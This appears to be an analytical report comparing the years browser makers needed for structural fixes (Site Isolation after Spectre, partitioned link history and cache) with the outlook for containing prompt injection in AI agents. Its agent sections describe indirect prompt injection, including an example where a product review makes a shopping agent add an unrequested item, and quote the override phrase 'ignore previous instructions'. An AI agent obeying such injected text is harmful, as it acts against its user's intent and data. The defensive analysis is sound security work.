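# How long fundamental architectural security fixes take, and what that implies for AI agents

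## What an architectural fix is, and how to measure how long it takes

Most security flaws in software are mistakes in particular lines of code, which a developer can correct in an update. Other flaws come from the way the parts of a system fit together, so no single correction helps. An architectural fix rebuilds the system so that an attacker gains little from such a flaw.

Web browsers needed an architectural fix after January 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks on computer processors that allowed code from one website to read data belonging to another. The lasting fix was to run each website in its own operating-system process. Chrome shipped this to desktop users within about six months. Firefox took almost four years on desktop computers and eight on Android phones, and Apple's Safari still lacked it by default in mid-2026. AI agents are language models that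 take actions through tools such as a web browser or an email account. They have a design flaw called prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads while doing a task can change what the agent does. The browser timelines are one basis for estimating how long agent makers will need to contain it.

### What a browser has to keep apart

Suppose a reader has her bank's page open in one tab and a news article with an advert in another. The advert is a small web page embedded in a frame on the news page, and its code runs on the reader's computer as soon as it loads. She has no way to check that code. If a criminal wrote it, he would want the data in the bank's tab, including her account balance, the cookie that keeps her logged in, and perhaps a password. The browser has to run the advert and still keep it away from the bank's page.

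The same-origin policy prevents a page from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (http or https), host and port (a number that identifies one service on a machine). http://example.com and https://example.com are different origins because their schemes differ, so a browser will stop a page from one reading the contents of the other, as W3C's *Same Origin Policy* illustrates. The policy is meant to let people visit sites they have no reason to trust without endangering their sessions on sites they do trust. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, the part of the HTML standard that defines origins, treats pages from different origins as "potentially hostile" to each other.

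A site is a coarser unit than an origin, made up of the scheme and the registered domain. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019), an account of how Google rebuilt Chrome, gives the example of the origin https://bar.foo.example.com:8000, which belongs to the site https://example.com. Browser makers work with sites because isolating every origin would break pages that rely on an old web feature, which lets pages on two subdomains of the same site agree to read each other. Up to 13.4% of page loads use this feature. Where unrelated people share a domain, as on github.io, Firefox consults a public list and treats each subdomain as a separate site, according to Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021).

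For Spectre, it matters which process all this happens in. A process is a running program with its own stretch of memory, which the operating system keeps other programs from reading. From about 2008, browsers began to run web pages in renderer processes, which have few privileges and must go through a more trusted part of the browser to do things like save a file. This protected the computer from web pages but did much less to protect web pages from one another, because several sites could share a renderer process. According to Mozilla, Firefox in April 2021 still ran ordinary web pages in just eight processes, so a dozen open sites had to share them, and it generally ran an embedded advert in the same process as the page around it.

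In that arrangement the bank's data and the advert's code can sit in the same memory, and the same-origin policy depends on browser code in the same process to refuse the advert's requests for data that is not its own. A side channel, which is any way to learn secret data from a by-product of computation such as how long an operation takes, bypasses that check. Spectre exploits the traces that a processor leaves when it works ahead on a guess. By timing its own memory accesses, a script can work out the contents of memory it has no permission to read. The attack needs no bug in the browser, and Reis and colleagues argue that browser makers therefore cannot stop it by fixing bugs one at a time.

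### How a web page can redirect an agent

An agent works in a loop. The language model receives the user's request and whatever the agent has read so far, chooses an action (open a page, click a button, type into a box), receives the result and chooses again. In an agentic browser, the agent does this with the user's logins, so it can reach most of what the user can.

Suppose the user asks such an agent to buy a white T-shirt from an online shop. The agent opens the product page and reads it, including the customer reviews. One reviewer has written that shopping assistants should also add the blue mug to the basket. The user never mentioned a mug, but the agent adds one. The reviewer caused this just by writing a review, without breaking into the shop or the computer.

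This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker places instructions in content that the agent fetches, rather than addressing the agent directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on real products. For instance, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page on screen, and instructions on that page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them. These attacks can do more harm when the model can act. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), writing for Chrome's security team, lists unwanted payments and leaked private data as possible results, and user reviews and third-party frames among the places where an attack can hide.

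The cause lies in how a language model takes in text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by passing the form's contents to the database in a way that rules out executing them. Language models have no equivalent fix, because a model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely.

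In both flaws, trusted and untrusted material sit in the same place, along with whatever is supposed to keep them apart. In the older browser design, one process could hold both the bank's data and the hostile advert's code, separated only by a check inside that process. In an agent, one prompt holds both the user's request and the stranger's review, separated only by how the model handles the prompt. In text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, Eric Lawrence, a browser security specialist at Microsoft, traces this pattern back to the basic design of most computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. Attackers learned to pass off data as program code, and processor makers eventually added a feature to mark the two more clearly. Lawrence says he does not know whether anyone could build a language model that keeps instructions and data apart.

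### Patches, partial mitigations and structural defences

A patch corrects one defect without changing the design. Reis and colleagues counted 94 bugs reported in Chrome from 2014 to 2018 that let an attacker bypass the same-origin policy. Developers ordinarily respond to such a bug with a patch, which permanently closes that hole but does not prevent the next one. The closest equivalent for an agent is a filter that blocks a phrase known from earlier attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions". This is weaker than a patch because an attacker can reword the phrase in endless ways, and David C advises developers to be wary of blocking phrases as a defense.

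A partial mitigation makes an attack harder or narrower without removing its cause. Spectre depends on measuring very short intervals, so in early 2018 browser makers made the clocks available to web pages less precise. This hindered the attack and reduced performance somewhat, but it left the secrets where they were. Mozilla calls the emergency measures of that period "band-aid" countermeasures, meant to be temporary. Most model-level defences for agents are also partial mitigations. Developers train the model on known attacks, mark web content so that the model gives it less weight than the user's words, or run a classifier, a second model that looks for injected instructions in each page. These defences can lower the rate of successful attacks a good deal, but they offer no guarantee. Parker says Chrome's classifier cannot flag everything.

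A structural defence is one the system's design enforces, so it holds even when an attacker controls the component it contains. The browser example is Site Isolation, which limits each renderer process to pages from one site. Spectre still works inside the advert's process, but the bank's data is in another one. Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) announced that 99% of desktop users had the feature and that Google planned to give web pages their precise clocks back. That is good evidence that its engineers regarded the two kinds of measure differently, since they were ready to drop a partial one once the structural one was in place.

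Chrome's agent has a similar limit. For each task, a gating function that never sees the text of web pages decides which origins are relevant, and the browser restricts the agent to those. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes this as an extension of Site Isolation. In the T-shirt example, the limit would keep an agent that had followed the instructions in the review out of the user's webmail, which is irrelevant to buying a shirt. It would not stop the agent from adding the mug to the basket, because the shop has to be on the list of allowed origins. To guard against wrong actions within the shop, Chrome relies on other layers, including a pause for the user's approval before payment.

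Structural defences in browsers have limits like these too. Site Isolation does not keep one site's images out of another site's process, and it depends on the operating system to keep processes separate. A defence is structural because of how it works, even if it covers only part of the problem.

### Milestones, and where to start the clock

The lag of a fix is the time from a stated starting event to a stated deployment milestone. Six events are useful for measuring it. In the table, "default-on" means active for ordinary users without their having to do anything.

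| Milestone | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw publicly demonstrated | A published attack that works | A warning that one might be possible |
| Workable design published | A design that copes with the existing web, or with ordinary agent tasks | A prototype that breaks much of either |
| Engineering begun | Changes to the product's own code | Discussion of whether to start |
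| First default-on release | One vendor turns the defence on for ordinary users | An experimental setting, or an option for companies |
| Default-on across the main vendors | Chrome, Firefox and Safari; for agents, the leading makers | One vendor's release, however many users it has |
| Weaker devices covered | Phones and computers with little memory | Protection for a selection of sites only |

Using the right-hand column changes the dates. Research browsers had separated sites into processes before Chrome did, but Reis and colleagues found that none of them was compatible enough to handle the full web. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* says that Chrome offered Site Isolation as an option from version 63 but didn't turn it on for desktop users until version 67. On Android, version 77 extended it only to phones with at least 2 GB of memory, and only for sites that users log into,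 so the last milestone is partly met.

Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2021) announced the feature on 2 November 2021, to reach users over the following weeks, while the engineers' own record, Mozilla's *[Experiment] Staged Rollout*, has the rollout starting on 9 November. The one-week difference hardly matters over four years. Safari's status matters more, because it determines whether all the main vendors have shipped the feature. In late May 2026, Sihui Liu proposed a test setting that imitates having the feature on by default, in *Introduce --site-isolation-enabled-by-default*, an entry in the bug tracker of WebKit, Safari's engine. The proposal suggests that the feature was not yet on by default in Safari.

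The choice of starting event can matter far more than any of this. Chrome turned on Site Isolation by default about six months after Spectre was disclosed, but around five years after engineering began. The figure is ten years if counted from Chrome's launch in 2008. Charlie Reis recalls in Chromium's *What's Up With Site Isolation* (2023), a recorded interview, that he and his colleagues had already considered the idea by then and judged it too complicated for the time. Their original aim was to limit the damage when an attacker took over a renderer process through an ordinary bug, and most of the work was done before Spectre was disclosed.

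The choice of starting event makes little difference for Firefox, because the disclosure of Spectre and the work on the fix came close together. Mozilla's *Project Fission* (2018), a planning page from April 2018, describes the project as a response to Spectre and lists code changes already in progress. The desktop lag is three years and ten months measured from the disclosure, and about three months shorter measured from the date of that page. The choice of end point matters more, because Site Isolation did not reach phones until 13 January 2026, eight years after the disclosure, according to Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2026).

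Choosing a start date is also difficult for agents. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, the demonstration by Greshake and colleagues from February 2023, and the first major publications on defence by design, in David C's account, from 2025. Depending on which date is used, agent makers had been working on the problem for more than three years, thirty-four months or less than one year by December 2025, when Parker described Chrome's limits on its agent. Public demonstration is probably the least bad starting point because it has a definite date and means the same thing for both technologies. Its drawback is that it makes a vendor with a long head start, as Chrome had, look fast.

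## 2000 to 2025: two browser leaks that took two decades to close

For years before Spectre, browsers had two other side channels that let a web page find out which other sites a person had visited. Both were public by February 2002. The structural fix for both was to store the browser's records separately for each site, so that a page can look up only what happened on its own site. Safari did this for its cache of downloaded files in 2013, Chrome followed in 2020 and Firefox in 2021. Chrome was the first to do it for visited links, in April 2025.

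### How link colours revealed browsing history

Browsers show links to visited pages in a different colour from other links. They used to keep one list of visited pages for all sites, so a link clicked on one site turned purple on every site that displayed it. A page could choose the colours, and its scripts could read the style of any element on the page. For example, a stranger's page could include a hidden link to a clinic's page about a particular illness. If a script found that the link was purple, the reader had visited the clinic's page. The script could check thousands of other addresses in the same way. A page without scripts could collect the same information by telling the browser to fetch a background image from the attacker's server for visited links only.

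Jesse Ruderman reported the problem to Mozilla in about 2000, in a bug report first titled *css on a:visited can load an image*. He also suggested two subtler methods, in which an attacker could time how long the browser took to draw the page, or make certain links visible only to people who had visited them and watch which ones they clicked. The engineer responsible for the bug replied, "I would not hold ship for this."

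Andrew Clover described the leak publicly on doxdesk in February 2002. He rated the risk as low and did not contact the browser makers, because he saw a general problem with no simple fix. One structural remedy on his list was to show a link as visited only if it points to the same domain as the current page. He thought this would be "a severe blow" to the usefulness of visited links.

In 2006 Jackson, Bortz and colleagues at Stanford University described a less drastic fix in *Protecting Browser State from Web Privacy Attacks*. When a user follows a link, the site that carries the link and the site it leads to can both observe the visit. If the browser shows the link as visited only on those two sites, neither learns anything it could not have recorded at the time. The group built this rule into a Firefox extension.

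Mozilla's engineers considered something similar soon afterwards. David Baron had opened the main bug report, *:visited support allows queries into global history*, in May 2002. He planned to let sites change only the colour of visited links and to hide that colour from scripts. When a commenter objected that people's clicks would still reveal their history, Baron suggested storing the sites that had led the user to each page and colouring a link only on those sites. Another contributor wanted visited links to show up on every blog he read, not just the one where he had first clicked them, so he preferred the original plan, which Mozilla adopted.

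### The 2010 change and what still leaked

By 2010, some tests of the attack checked 210,000 addresses a minute, according to Mozilla's *privacy-related changes coming to CSS :visited* (2010). On 31 March that year, Mozilla's *Plugging the CSS History Leak* (2010) announced three changes to Firefox. Sites would be able to change only the colours of a visited link, so a visited link could no longer load its own image or move other parts of the page. Firefox would work out both the visited and unvisited styles for every link, so that both kinds would take about the same time to lay out. A script that requested a link's style would always get the unvisited one. By May, Safari's WebKit engine was also restricting visited-link styles.

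The designers knew this was only a partial mitigation. Sid Stamm, who wrote the announcement, was mostly worried about how fast an attack could check links, and expected the remaining timing attacks to manage only tens of links a minute. Baron wrote that the design did not cover attacks that rely on the user's clicks and might not stop attacks that use very fine timing, the two methods Ruderman had suggested about ten years earlier. The browser still kept one global list of visited links, and any page that found a new way to tell how a link had been drawn could read from it.

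People kept finding new ways to detect visited links. A later Mozilla bug report describes one that worked on Firefox 21. The browser first drew each link as unvisited and then, if its history lookup found a match, drew it again. The attacker's page slowed the drawing by adding heavy shadows to links or repeating them hundreds of times, then counted the slow frames. An extra slow frame meant the link had been visited. As recently as 27 July 2026, Apple's *About the security content of Safari 26.6* (2026) listed a patch for a flaw that could let websites learn whether a user had visited a given link. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-64713* (2026) traces the flaw to a timestamp for when a page's largest element appears, which Safari gave to pages at full precision instead of rounding it to 4 milliseconds as the standard requires.

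### Filing visited links by site

Chrome's engineers were discussing a prototype of the structural fix in June 2023. Chrome now stores each visited link under a key with three parts: the link's address, the top-level site (the one in the address bar) and the origin of the frame that contained the link. If someone follows a link to the clinic from a patients' forum, Chrome records the clinic's address together with the forum. The same link on the stranger's page appears unvisited because the forum's entry doesn't match. Any timing attack by a script on that page can reveal only clicks made on the page's own site.

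As an exception, a site may show links to its own pages as visited however the user reached them, since its servers could have logged those visits anyway. Without this exception, someone who had reached two wiki articles from an outside page would see links to both shown as unvisited in a third article (Seevers, 2025, *Making :visited more private*).

The team also had to decide what counts as "visited". At a September 2023 standards meeting, recorded in W3C's *Partitioning :visited links history* (2023), Kyra Seevers of Google explained that Chrome had been counting every page in the browser's history, including addresses the user had typed. The new design counts clicks and some navigations started by scripts. Emilio Cobos Álvarez of Mozilla warned that the history database could grow, because a link clicked in ten places would need ten entries. Seevers replied that, based on rough figures,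 people seldom reach a page from many different sites. Chrome first recorded the new keys in a separate database without changing how links looked, partly to test how much the database would grow and partly so that users would not start with a blank history.

The new design reached users in Chrome 136 on 29 April 2025, according to Chrome for Developers (2025). It covers Chrome on desktop and Android but not on iPhones, where it depends on changes to WebKit. In *Intent to Ship*, Seevers expected other browsers to follow within a couple of years. Firefox's bug report for the change, *Key :visited per origin*, dates from 2017 and was still open in 2025. Safari's flaw of July 2026 suggests that its list of visited links was still global too.

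### The shared cache

A browser stores the images, fonts and scripts it downloads in a cache so that it can reuse them. In November 2000, Edward Felten and Michael Schneider showed in *Timing Attacks on Web Privacy* that this reuse is also a side channel, which can reveal the sites a person has visited. For example, a page can load an image from a clinic's site and compare its loading time with those of control files that are unlikely to be in the cache. If the image loads much faster, the browser probably had a copy, and the person has probably visited the clinic's site.

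Readers of the security mailing list Bugtraq were not very alarmed. Bihlmeyer (2000) found the attack plausible but doubted it would work so well in practice. Clover (2000) thought that calling it very reliable and very dangerous went too far. Fourteen months later, Clover published the visited-link leak and presented it as a simpler and more accurate way to get the same information.

Chrome for Developers describes a more harmful attack that came later, in which the same cache could expose what people had written as well as which sites they had visited. Some websites display a particular image when a search finds nothing. If a webmail service does this, a hostile page can open a tab that searches the user's mail for a chosen word, then check whether the "no results" image is in the cache. If it isn't, the word probably appears somewhere in the user's mail.

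Felten and Schneider had proposed the remedy in 2000 and called it "domain tagging". The browser looks up a stored file by both its address and the site it was stored for. If a news site and a shop use the same font, the browser downloads it separately for each. The hostile page's request for the clinic's image is slow whether or not the reader has visited the clinic's site, because the hostile page's part of the cache has no copy. Jackson and colleagues also built this as a Firefox extension in 2006. Several thousand people downloaded it, and none complained that it slowed their browser.

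Safari was the first main browser to split its cache this way. Mozilla's *Intent to ship* gives the year as 2013 and links to the WebKit bug. (Chromium's 2020 announcement of its own version says Safari did it "eight years ago", which would be 2012.) Safari's key adds the top-level site to the file's address. Chrome's also includes the site of the frame, so an advert embedded in a news page can't probe what that page has loaded. Google introduced its split cache gradually from Chrome 86, which came out on 6 October 2020 according to gHacks' *Google is changing Chrome's caching to prevent snooping and improve security*. Firefox followed with version 85 in January 2021.

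Google measured how the fix affected Chrome's performance. The rate at which Chrome failed to find a file in its cache rose by about 3.6%, and the share of data it fetched from the network rose by around 4%. The time until something first appeared on the screen changed by only about 0.3%.

The first version still missed a case. An attacker could send a tab to the victim site and then to a file that the site was known to use. Because the tab was on the victim site, Chrome looked in that site's part of the cache, and the loading time revealed whether the file was there. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* describes a fix that adds a marker to the cache key for cross-site navigations of this kind. This was a much smaller change than the original split.

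### Why the fixes took so long

| Milestone | Visited links | Shared cache |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | February 2002 | November 2000 |
| Researchers release a working version | 2006 | 2006 |
| Chrome's project announced | June 2023 | July 2019 |
| First default-on release | Chrome, April 2025 (23 years) | Safari, 2013 (12 to 13 years) |
| Default-on in Chrome, Firefox and Safari | Apparently not by July 2026 (over 24 years) | January 2021 (20 years) |

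Counting from Ruderman's report would add more than a year to the figures for visited links. Very little of either lag was engineering time. From the public start of each project, Chrome took about fifteen months to split its cache and just under two years to split its link history. In both cases, that was less than a tenth of the time since disclosure. Some design work must have come earlier, but for most of the delay, either no browser maker had decided to do the job or only Apple had.

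One reason is that some engineers did not think the harm was serious. In 2002 the engineer assigned to Ruderman's Mozilla bug report, *possible to check if a site has been visited*, called the leak "pretty limited" and said he might close the report without a fix. In a comment on Baron's report, a colleague called the exploit "basically academic". Others disagreed, and Baron himself worried that nobody knew what an attacker could do with the information. But Mozilla lowered the bug from "mustfix" to "investigate" and then, by about 2006, to a fourth-level priority. The sceptics underestimated how much people would use the leak. In a comment on the 2010 announcement, a representative of AddToAny, which makes buttons for sharing web pages, said the company had been using it for years on more than 100,000 publishers' sites. Its script checked some 200 addresses to find out which sharing services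 a visitor used and list those first.

The other objection was that the fixes would slow browsing. When people proposed a per-site rule for visited links in 2008, a Mozilla contributor replied that checking the origin of every link would probably make pages noticeably slower to load. A Chromium reviewer wrote in 2020 that "the main concern was performance" with splitting the cache, and approved the change because Google's measurements showed that the average user would not notice a difference. Those measurements can't show how much a split cache would have slowed browsing on the connections of 2000. They do show that the concern persisted after it was no longer justified, which was the case by 2013 at the latest, when Safari's users were already browsing with a split cache. Safari also made Chrome's decision easier because, as the reviewer noted, any website that relied on the shared cache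 would already have failed in Safari.

Finally, there was no emergency to set a deadline, as there later would be with Spectre. An early commenter on Baron's report predicted that Mozilla might not face much pressure to act, since Microsoft's browser had the same flaw and the fault lay in the CSS standard. When Mozilla acted, Stamm (2010) wrote in *turning off the :visited privacy leak* that "the stars have finally aligned", citing factors including the state of the Firefox code, the research and the need.

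The 2010 change made a fix much less urgent. Cobos Álvarez thought filing links by site would be a sounder defence and would simplify Firefox's code, but in the years after 2017 he described it as more work than he had time for. At the 2023 meeting he said he knew of no working attack on Firefox. When an automated reminder prompted him to consider raising the bug's low severity rating, he replied that the rating seemed fair. Some of the people still pressing for a fix were tired of the mitigation itself. Tab Atkins-Bittner of Google, who works on the CSS standard, told the meeting he had wanted to solve the problem for ten years, and complained about how little the 2010 rules let designers do with links.

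## January 2018: Spectre and the emergency measures in browsers

Visited links and the shared cache let a page find out which sites someone had visited, but Spectre could let it read another site's data, such as a password typed there. The attack became public on 3 January 2018, and within five days Microsoft, Mozilla, Google and Apple had all changed their browsers to hinder it. They made clocks less precise, switched off a feature that could serve as a clock, and began to change the machine code that browsers generate from web pages' JavaScript. These changes did not remove the cause, and by the end of May Chrome's security team had stopped expecting any defence inside a shared process to hold.

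### How Spectre works

A processor is far faster than the main memory that holds most of a program's data. Fetching one value can take several hundred clock cycles, so the processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast hardware memory called a cache, which is separate from the browser's cache of downloaded files. Programs are full of branches, points where the next step depends on some value. When that value is slow to arrive, the processor predicts the outcome from past outcomes and works ahead. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and goes back to the branch. Engineers call this speculative execution, and for decades they thought wrong predictions were harmless because the program never received the results.

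Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* that a processor's wrong predictions can leak data. When the processor predicts wrongly, it restores its own working values, but whatever it fetched because of the prediction stays in the cache, where a script can detect it by timing memory reads.

Take the bank's tab and the hostile advert again, running in one process. Somewhere in that process's memory is the first letter of the reader's password, a K, which the computer stores as the number 75. A letter like this takes up one byte, and a byte can have 256 values, from 0 to 255. The advert's script has a list of 16 numbers and a table of 256 entries. Each entry sits in its own cache line, the small block of memory that a processor copies into the cache in one go. The attack has six steps:

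1. The script reads items from its list over and over, always asking for a position that exists. Before each read, the browser's code checks that the position is within the list. The check always passes, so the processor comes to predict that it will.
2. The script reads a large amount of unrelated data, which pushes the table and the list's length out of the cache.
3. The script asks for item 5,000 of its 16-item list. Counting from the start of the list, that is where the K happens to be. The check needs the list's length, which is now slow to fetch, so the processor predicts a pass and reads the byte, 75.
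4. The script's next instruction is to read the table entry whose number matches the byte. Still working ahead, the processor fetches entry 75, which puts it in the cache.
5. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the 75, and the script never receives it.
6. The script times a read of each of the 256 entries. Entry 75 is fast and the rest are slow, so the byte was 75, the letter K.

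The script then requests item 5,001 to get the next letter. It can repeat any attempt that fails, so the attack doesn't have to work every time. The processor can also run far ahead before it detects its mistake. On one test machine, the attack still worked when Kocher and colleagues put 188 simple instructions between the check and the forbidden read.

Kocher and colleagues confirmed the flaw in processors from Intel and AMD and in several phone chips. Their C version of the attack read about 10 kilobytes a second. Their JavaScript version, running in Chrome, read private memory from the renderer process it ran in. According to a Mozilla security advisory (2018), Microsoft's researchers also got the attack to work from JavaScript and showed that a malicious page could read data from other websites or from the browser itself.

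### Why checks in software were no longer enough

A browser can run a stranger's code beside other people's data because it controls how that code is translated into machine instructions. Before each risky operation it inserts a check, for example that a position lies within a list or that an object has the type the code expects. According to WebKit, Spectre made it possible to bypass almost all the position checks in Safari's JavaScript engine and all the type checks. In the example above, the check correctly refused the request, but the byte had already left a trace in the cache.

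McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, who worked on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, built both attacks and defences. In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), they concluded that an attacker could write a "universal read gadget" on most processors then in use, in most programming languages that give access to a clock. This is a function that takes any address in the process's memory and returns what is stored there. Earlier timing attacks could only pick up calculations that a program actually carried out, so developers could concentrate on protecting a few sensitive routines, such as encryption. A universal read gadget can reach data that no code is using at the time. An attacker can use it to steal a password or a login cookie, but not to change what is in memory.

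Researchers disclosed a related attack, Meltdown, at the same time. It let programs read the memory of the operating system's core, and operating system updates mostly fixed it. In *Long-Term Consequences Of Spectre And Its Mitigations*, the programmer Robert O'Callahan (2018) already considered Meltdown fixed by 17 January and Spectre much more difficult. Spectre exploited processors that were working as their designers had intended, and McIlroy and colleagues called it a design flaw in essentially every high-performance processor.

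### Less precise clocks

Step 6 needs a clock, and clocks were the quickest thing for browser makers to change. Browser makers reduced the precision of performance.now(), the function scripts usually use to measure short intervals. They also switched off SharedArrayBuffer, a feature that lets parts of a web application running at the same time share memory.

| Browser | New precision of performance.now() | SharedArrayBuffer | Date in January 2018 |
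|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and Internet Explorer 11 | 20 microseconds, plus up to 20 of random jitter | Removed from Edge | 3 January |
| Firefox | 20 microseconds | Disabled | 4 January |
| Chrome | 100 microseconds, plus 100 of random jitter | Disabled | 5 January for SharedArrayBuffer; the clock change came with Chrome 64 |
| Safari | 1 millisecond (1,000 microseconds) | Disabled | 8 January |

The jitter makes it harder for a script to find exactly when the clock ticks. In *Mitigating speculative execution side-channel attacks in Microsoft Edge and Internet Explorer*, Hazen (2018) expected Microsoft's two changes to make it substantially harder for a script to work out what was in the cache. The other companies promised less. Mozilla called its changes "partial, short-term" in *Mitigations landing for new class of timing attack* (2018). McIlroy (2018) told a web standards mailing list that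 Google meant Chrome's coarser clock to be temporary but had no date for restoring the old one.

SharedArrayBuffer mattered because the official clocks were already too coarse for the basic attack. On a 3 GHz processor, a few hundred cycles last about a tenth of a microsecond, while performance.now() in Firefox and Microsoft's browsers had been precise to 5 microseconds. Google had also made Chrome's clock less accurate to discourage timing attacks. Kocher and colleagues therefore built their own clock. They started a second thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) that only counted down in shared memory. The main script timed each read by comparing the count before and after it. McIlroy and colleagues found that such a clock could distinguish individual cache hits from misses. Switching off SharedArrayBuffer probably hindered attackers more than reducing the precision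 of performance.now() from 5 microseconds to 20 did.

It also broke legitimate applications. Browsers had added shared memory, which lets threads communicate very quickly, so that demanding programs could run on the web. Mozilla had been providing it since 2016. Reis and colleagues name AutoCAD, a technical drawing program, among the web applications that stopped working properly. Mark Rejhon, founder of the display-testing site TestUFO, complained in a Mozilla bug report that the coarser clocks would force sites like his to tell visitors how to reconfigure their browsers, which he thought less secure. According to Chromium's *Mitigating Side-Channel Attacks*, Google later disabled precise timers in WebGL, the web's 3D graphics interface, starting with Chrome 65.

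### How attackers got round the clocks

Browser makers had reason to doubt this approach before Spectre appeared. *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them* (Schwarz, Maurice and colleagues, 2017) described other ways to measure time in the major browsers that were orders of magnitude more precise than the official clocks, and warned that quick fixes could create "a false sense of security". A browser maker would have to find every such clock and make it less precise, and Chrome's security team thought it difficult even to list them all.

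An attacker can also use a coarse clock by amplifying the signal. Suppose a fast read and a slow read differ by a time δ, and the clock is never wrong by more than B. The script repeats the operation N times and checks the clock only at the end. The difference has grown to N × δ, but the clock's error is still at most B. Once N is larger than roughly B/δ, the attacker can tell whether the reads were fast or slow.

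McIlroy and colleagues, who proved a general version of this result, give the example of a 3-nanosecond difference and a clock precise to 1,000 nanoseconds, for which about 330 repetitions would be enough. With Safari's 1-millisecond clock, the same difference would need about 330,000. Jitter raises the number of repetitions but does not prevent the measurement, because the error it adds must also stay within a fixed limit for the clock to keep time. The only complete remedy along these lines would be to remove the processor shortcuts that make some operations faster than others.

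The need for amplification slowed the attack but didn't prevent it. Aleph Security (2018) reported in June that its researchers had overcome browsers' timing mitigations, though this made the attack much slower. McIlroy and colleagues leaked a little over 10 bytes a second from JavaScript with a coarse clock.

Those early techniques read the secret again for each repetition, which works less well if some of the reads fail. In March 2021, Röttger and Janc (2021), security engineers at Google, published a demonstration that needs to read it only once. They exploited the rule by which many processors choose what to discard from a full cache to turn one read into a timing difference large enough for a coarse clock to measure. On Chrome 88 and an Intel processor, their web page leaked 1 kilobyte a second without a high-precision timer. Another version leaked 60 bytes a second using clocks no more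 precise than 1 millisecond, the limit Safari adopted in 2018.

At 60 bytes a second, a script that knew where to look could copy a 32-character login cookie in about half a second. Reis and colleagues found that a typical Chrome renderer process without Site Isolation held about 87 megabytes in late 2018. Reading all of that would take more than two weeks at 60 bytes a second, or about a day at 1 kilobyte a second. A coarse clock therefore offers some protection, but less against an attacker who knows how a browser arranges its memory.

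### Changes to the compiler

The other emergency measures targeted steps 3 and 4. A browser's JavaScript engine includes a compiler, which translates scripts into machine instructions, so browser makers could have it add instructions that make a wrong prediction harmless.

With index masking, the compiler adds arithmetic that forces every position into the permitted range, and the processor has to do this arithmetic even when it is working ahead. Safari calculates the mask by rounding the list's length up to a power of two and subtracting one, so a 16-item list has a mask of 15. Combining 5,000 with 15 bit by bit gives 8, so the hostile script in the example would read item 8 of its own list instead of the K. Rounding up leaves a small gap, because a 20-item list gets a mask of 31 and a script can still reach the twelve positions just past its end.

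V8's version has no such gap. A Mozilla engineer with the username jandem planned to test the same formula in Firefox:

`mask = ((index - limit) & ~index) >> 31`

`index = index & mask`

Here `&` keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers, `~` flips every bit, and `>> 31` copies the leftmost bit, which is 1 for negative numbers, into all 32 places. If the position is valid, `index - limit` is negative, so the mask is all ones and the position stays the same, but if the position is too high, the mask is all zeros and the position becomes 0.

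Checks on an object's type needed a different method, because they involve no position to mask. Apple's engineers used pointer poisoning, which scrambles the pointers (stored memory addresses) in each type of object with a number specific to that type. If a wrong prediction makes the code treat one type of object as another, the code unscrambles the pointer with the wrong number and gets an address where there is very probably no memory. V8's engineers built a related method, in which the compiled code keeps a marker that is 1 while the processor's predictions are right and 0 after a wrong one. The code combines the marker with every address before reading from it, so after a wrong prediction the processor can read only from address zero.

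The bluntest method was a speculation barrier, an instruction that makes the processor wait for the result of a check, which removes most of the benefit of working ahead. When McIlroy and colleagues put a barrier at every branch, V8 ran 2.8 times slower on Octane, a set of JavaScript speed tests. The marker slowed the same tests by 19%, and index masking slowed them by 10%. WebKit reported that its index masking slowed another benchmark by less than 2.5%.

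Google shipped some of these methods in Chrome 64 to 67. V8's *Untrusted code mitigations* reports a slowdown ranging from negligible on the Speedometer benchmark to 15% on heavy computation. Most people would hardly notice the slowdown, but it affected the kind of demanding application that had also lost SharedArrayBuffer.

### What the compiler could not cover

These methods protect only the places where engineers apply them, and a browser has many places where a wrong prediction might leak something. Besides the code it generates from scripts, it contains millions of lines of C++, much of which scripts can call. Even finished protections were easy to remove by mistake. One V8 engineer added an optimisation that accidentally removed some of the Spectre mitigations, because they do nothing when a program runs correctly and so look like wasted work.

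New forms of the attack were a bigger problem. The example with the K is what researchers call variant 1. Variant 4 relies on a different prediction. When a program writes to memory and then reads from it, the processor may predict that the two operations use different locations and do the read early. If they use the same location, the read returns the old value. If the old value was a number the attacker chose and the new one is a pointer, the processor briefly treats the attacker's number as an address and reads whatever is there. Masking doesn't help, because no check has failed.

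McIlroy and colleagues wrote that variant 4 "defeats everything we could think of". To protect just one kind of temporary storage, they would have had to redesign the part of V8's compiler that produces machine code. They thought the redesign might take years, with no guarantee that it would be complete.

Reis and colleagues compared the available strategies against four types of Spectre attack on data in the attacker's own process. They judged that coarser clocks partly mitigated all four. Compiler changes fully mitigated two and partly mitigated a third, but did not mitigate variant 4. Site Isolation fully mitigated all four. Reis and colleagues had built Site Isolation themselves, but the V8 team, whose own work they ranked lower, had reached the same conclusion. Unlike Site Isolation, coarser clocks and compiler changes give some protection against attacks that reach into other processes.

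The 2021 demonstration is much better evidence against coarser clocks as a defence than against compiler mitigations. It used variant 1, and Röttger and Janc acknowledged that software could block the technique they chose. V8 also turns off its compiler mitigations by default wherever Chrome isolates sites, and by 2021 Chrome isolated sites on desktop computers.

### The time these measures bought

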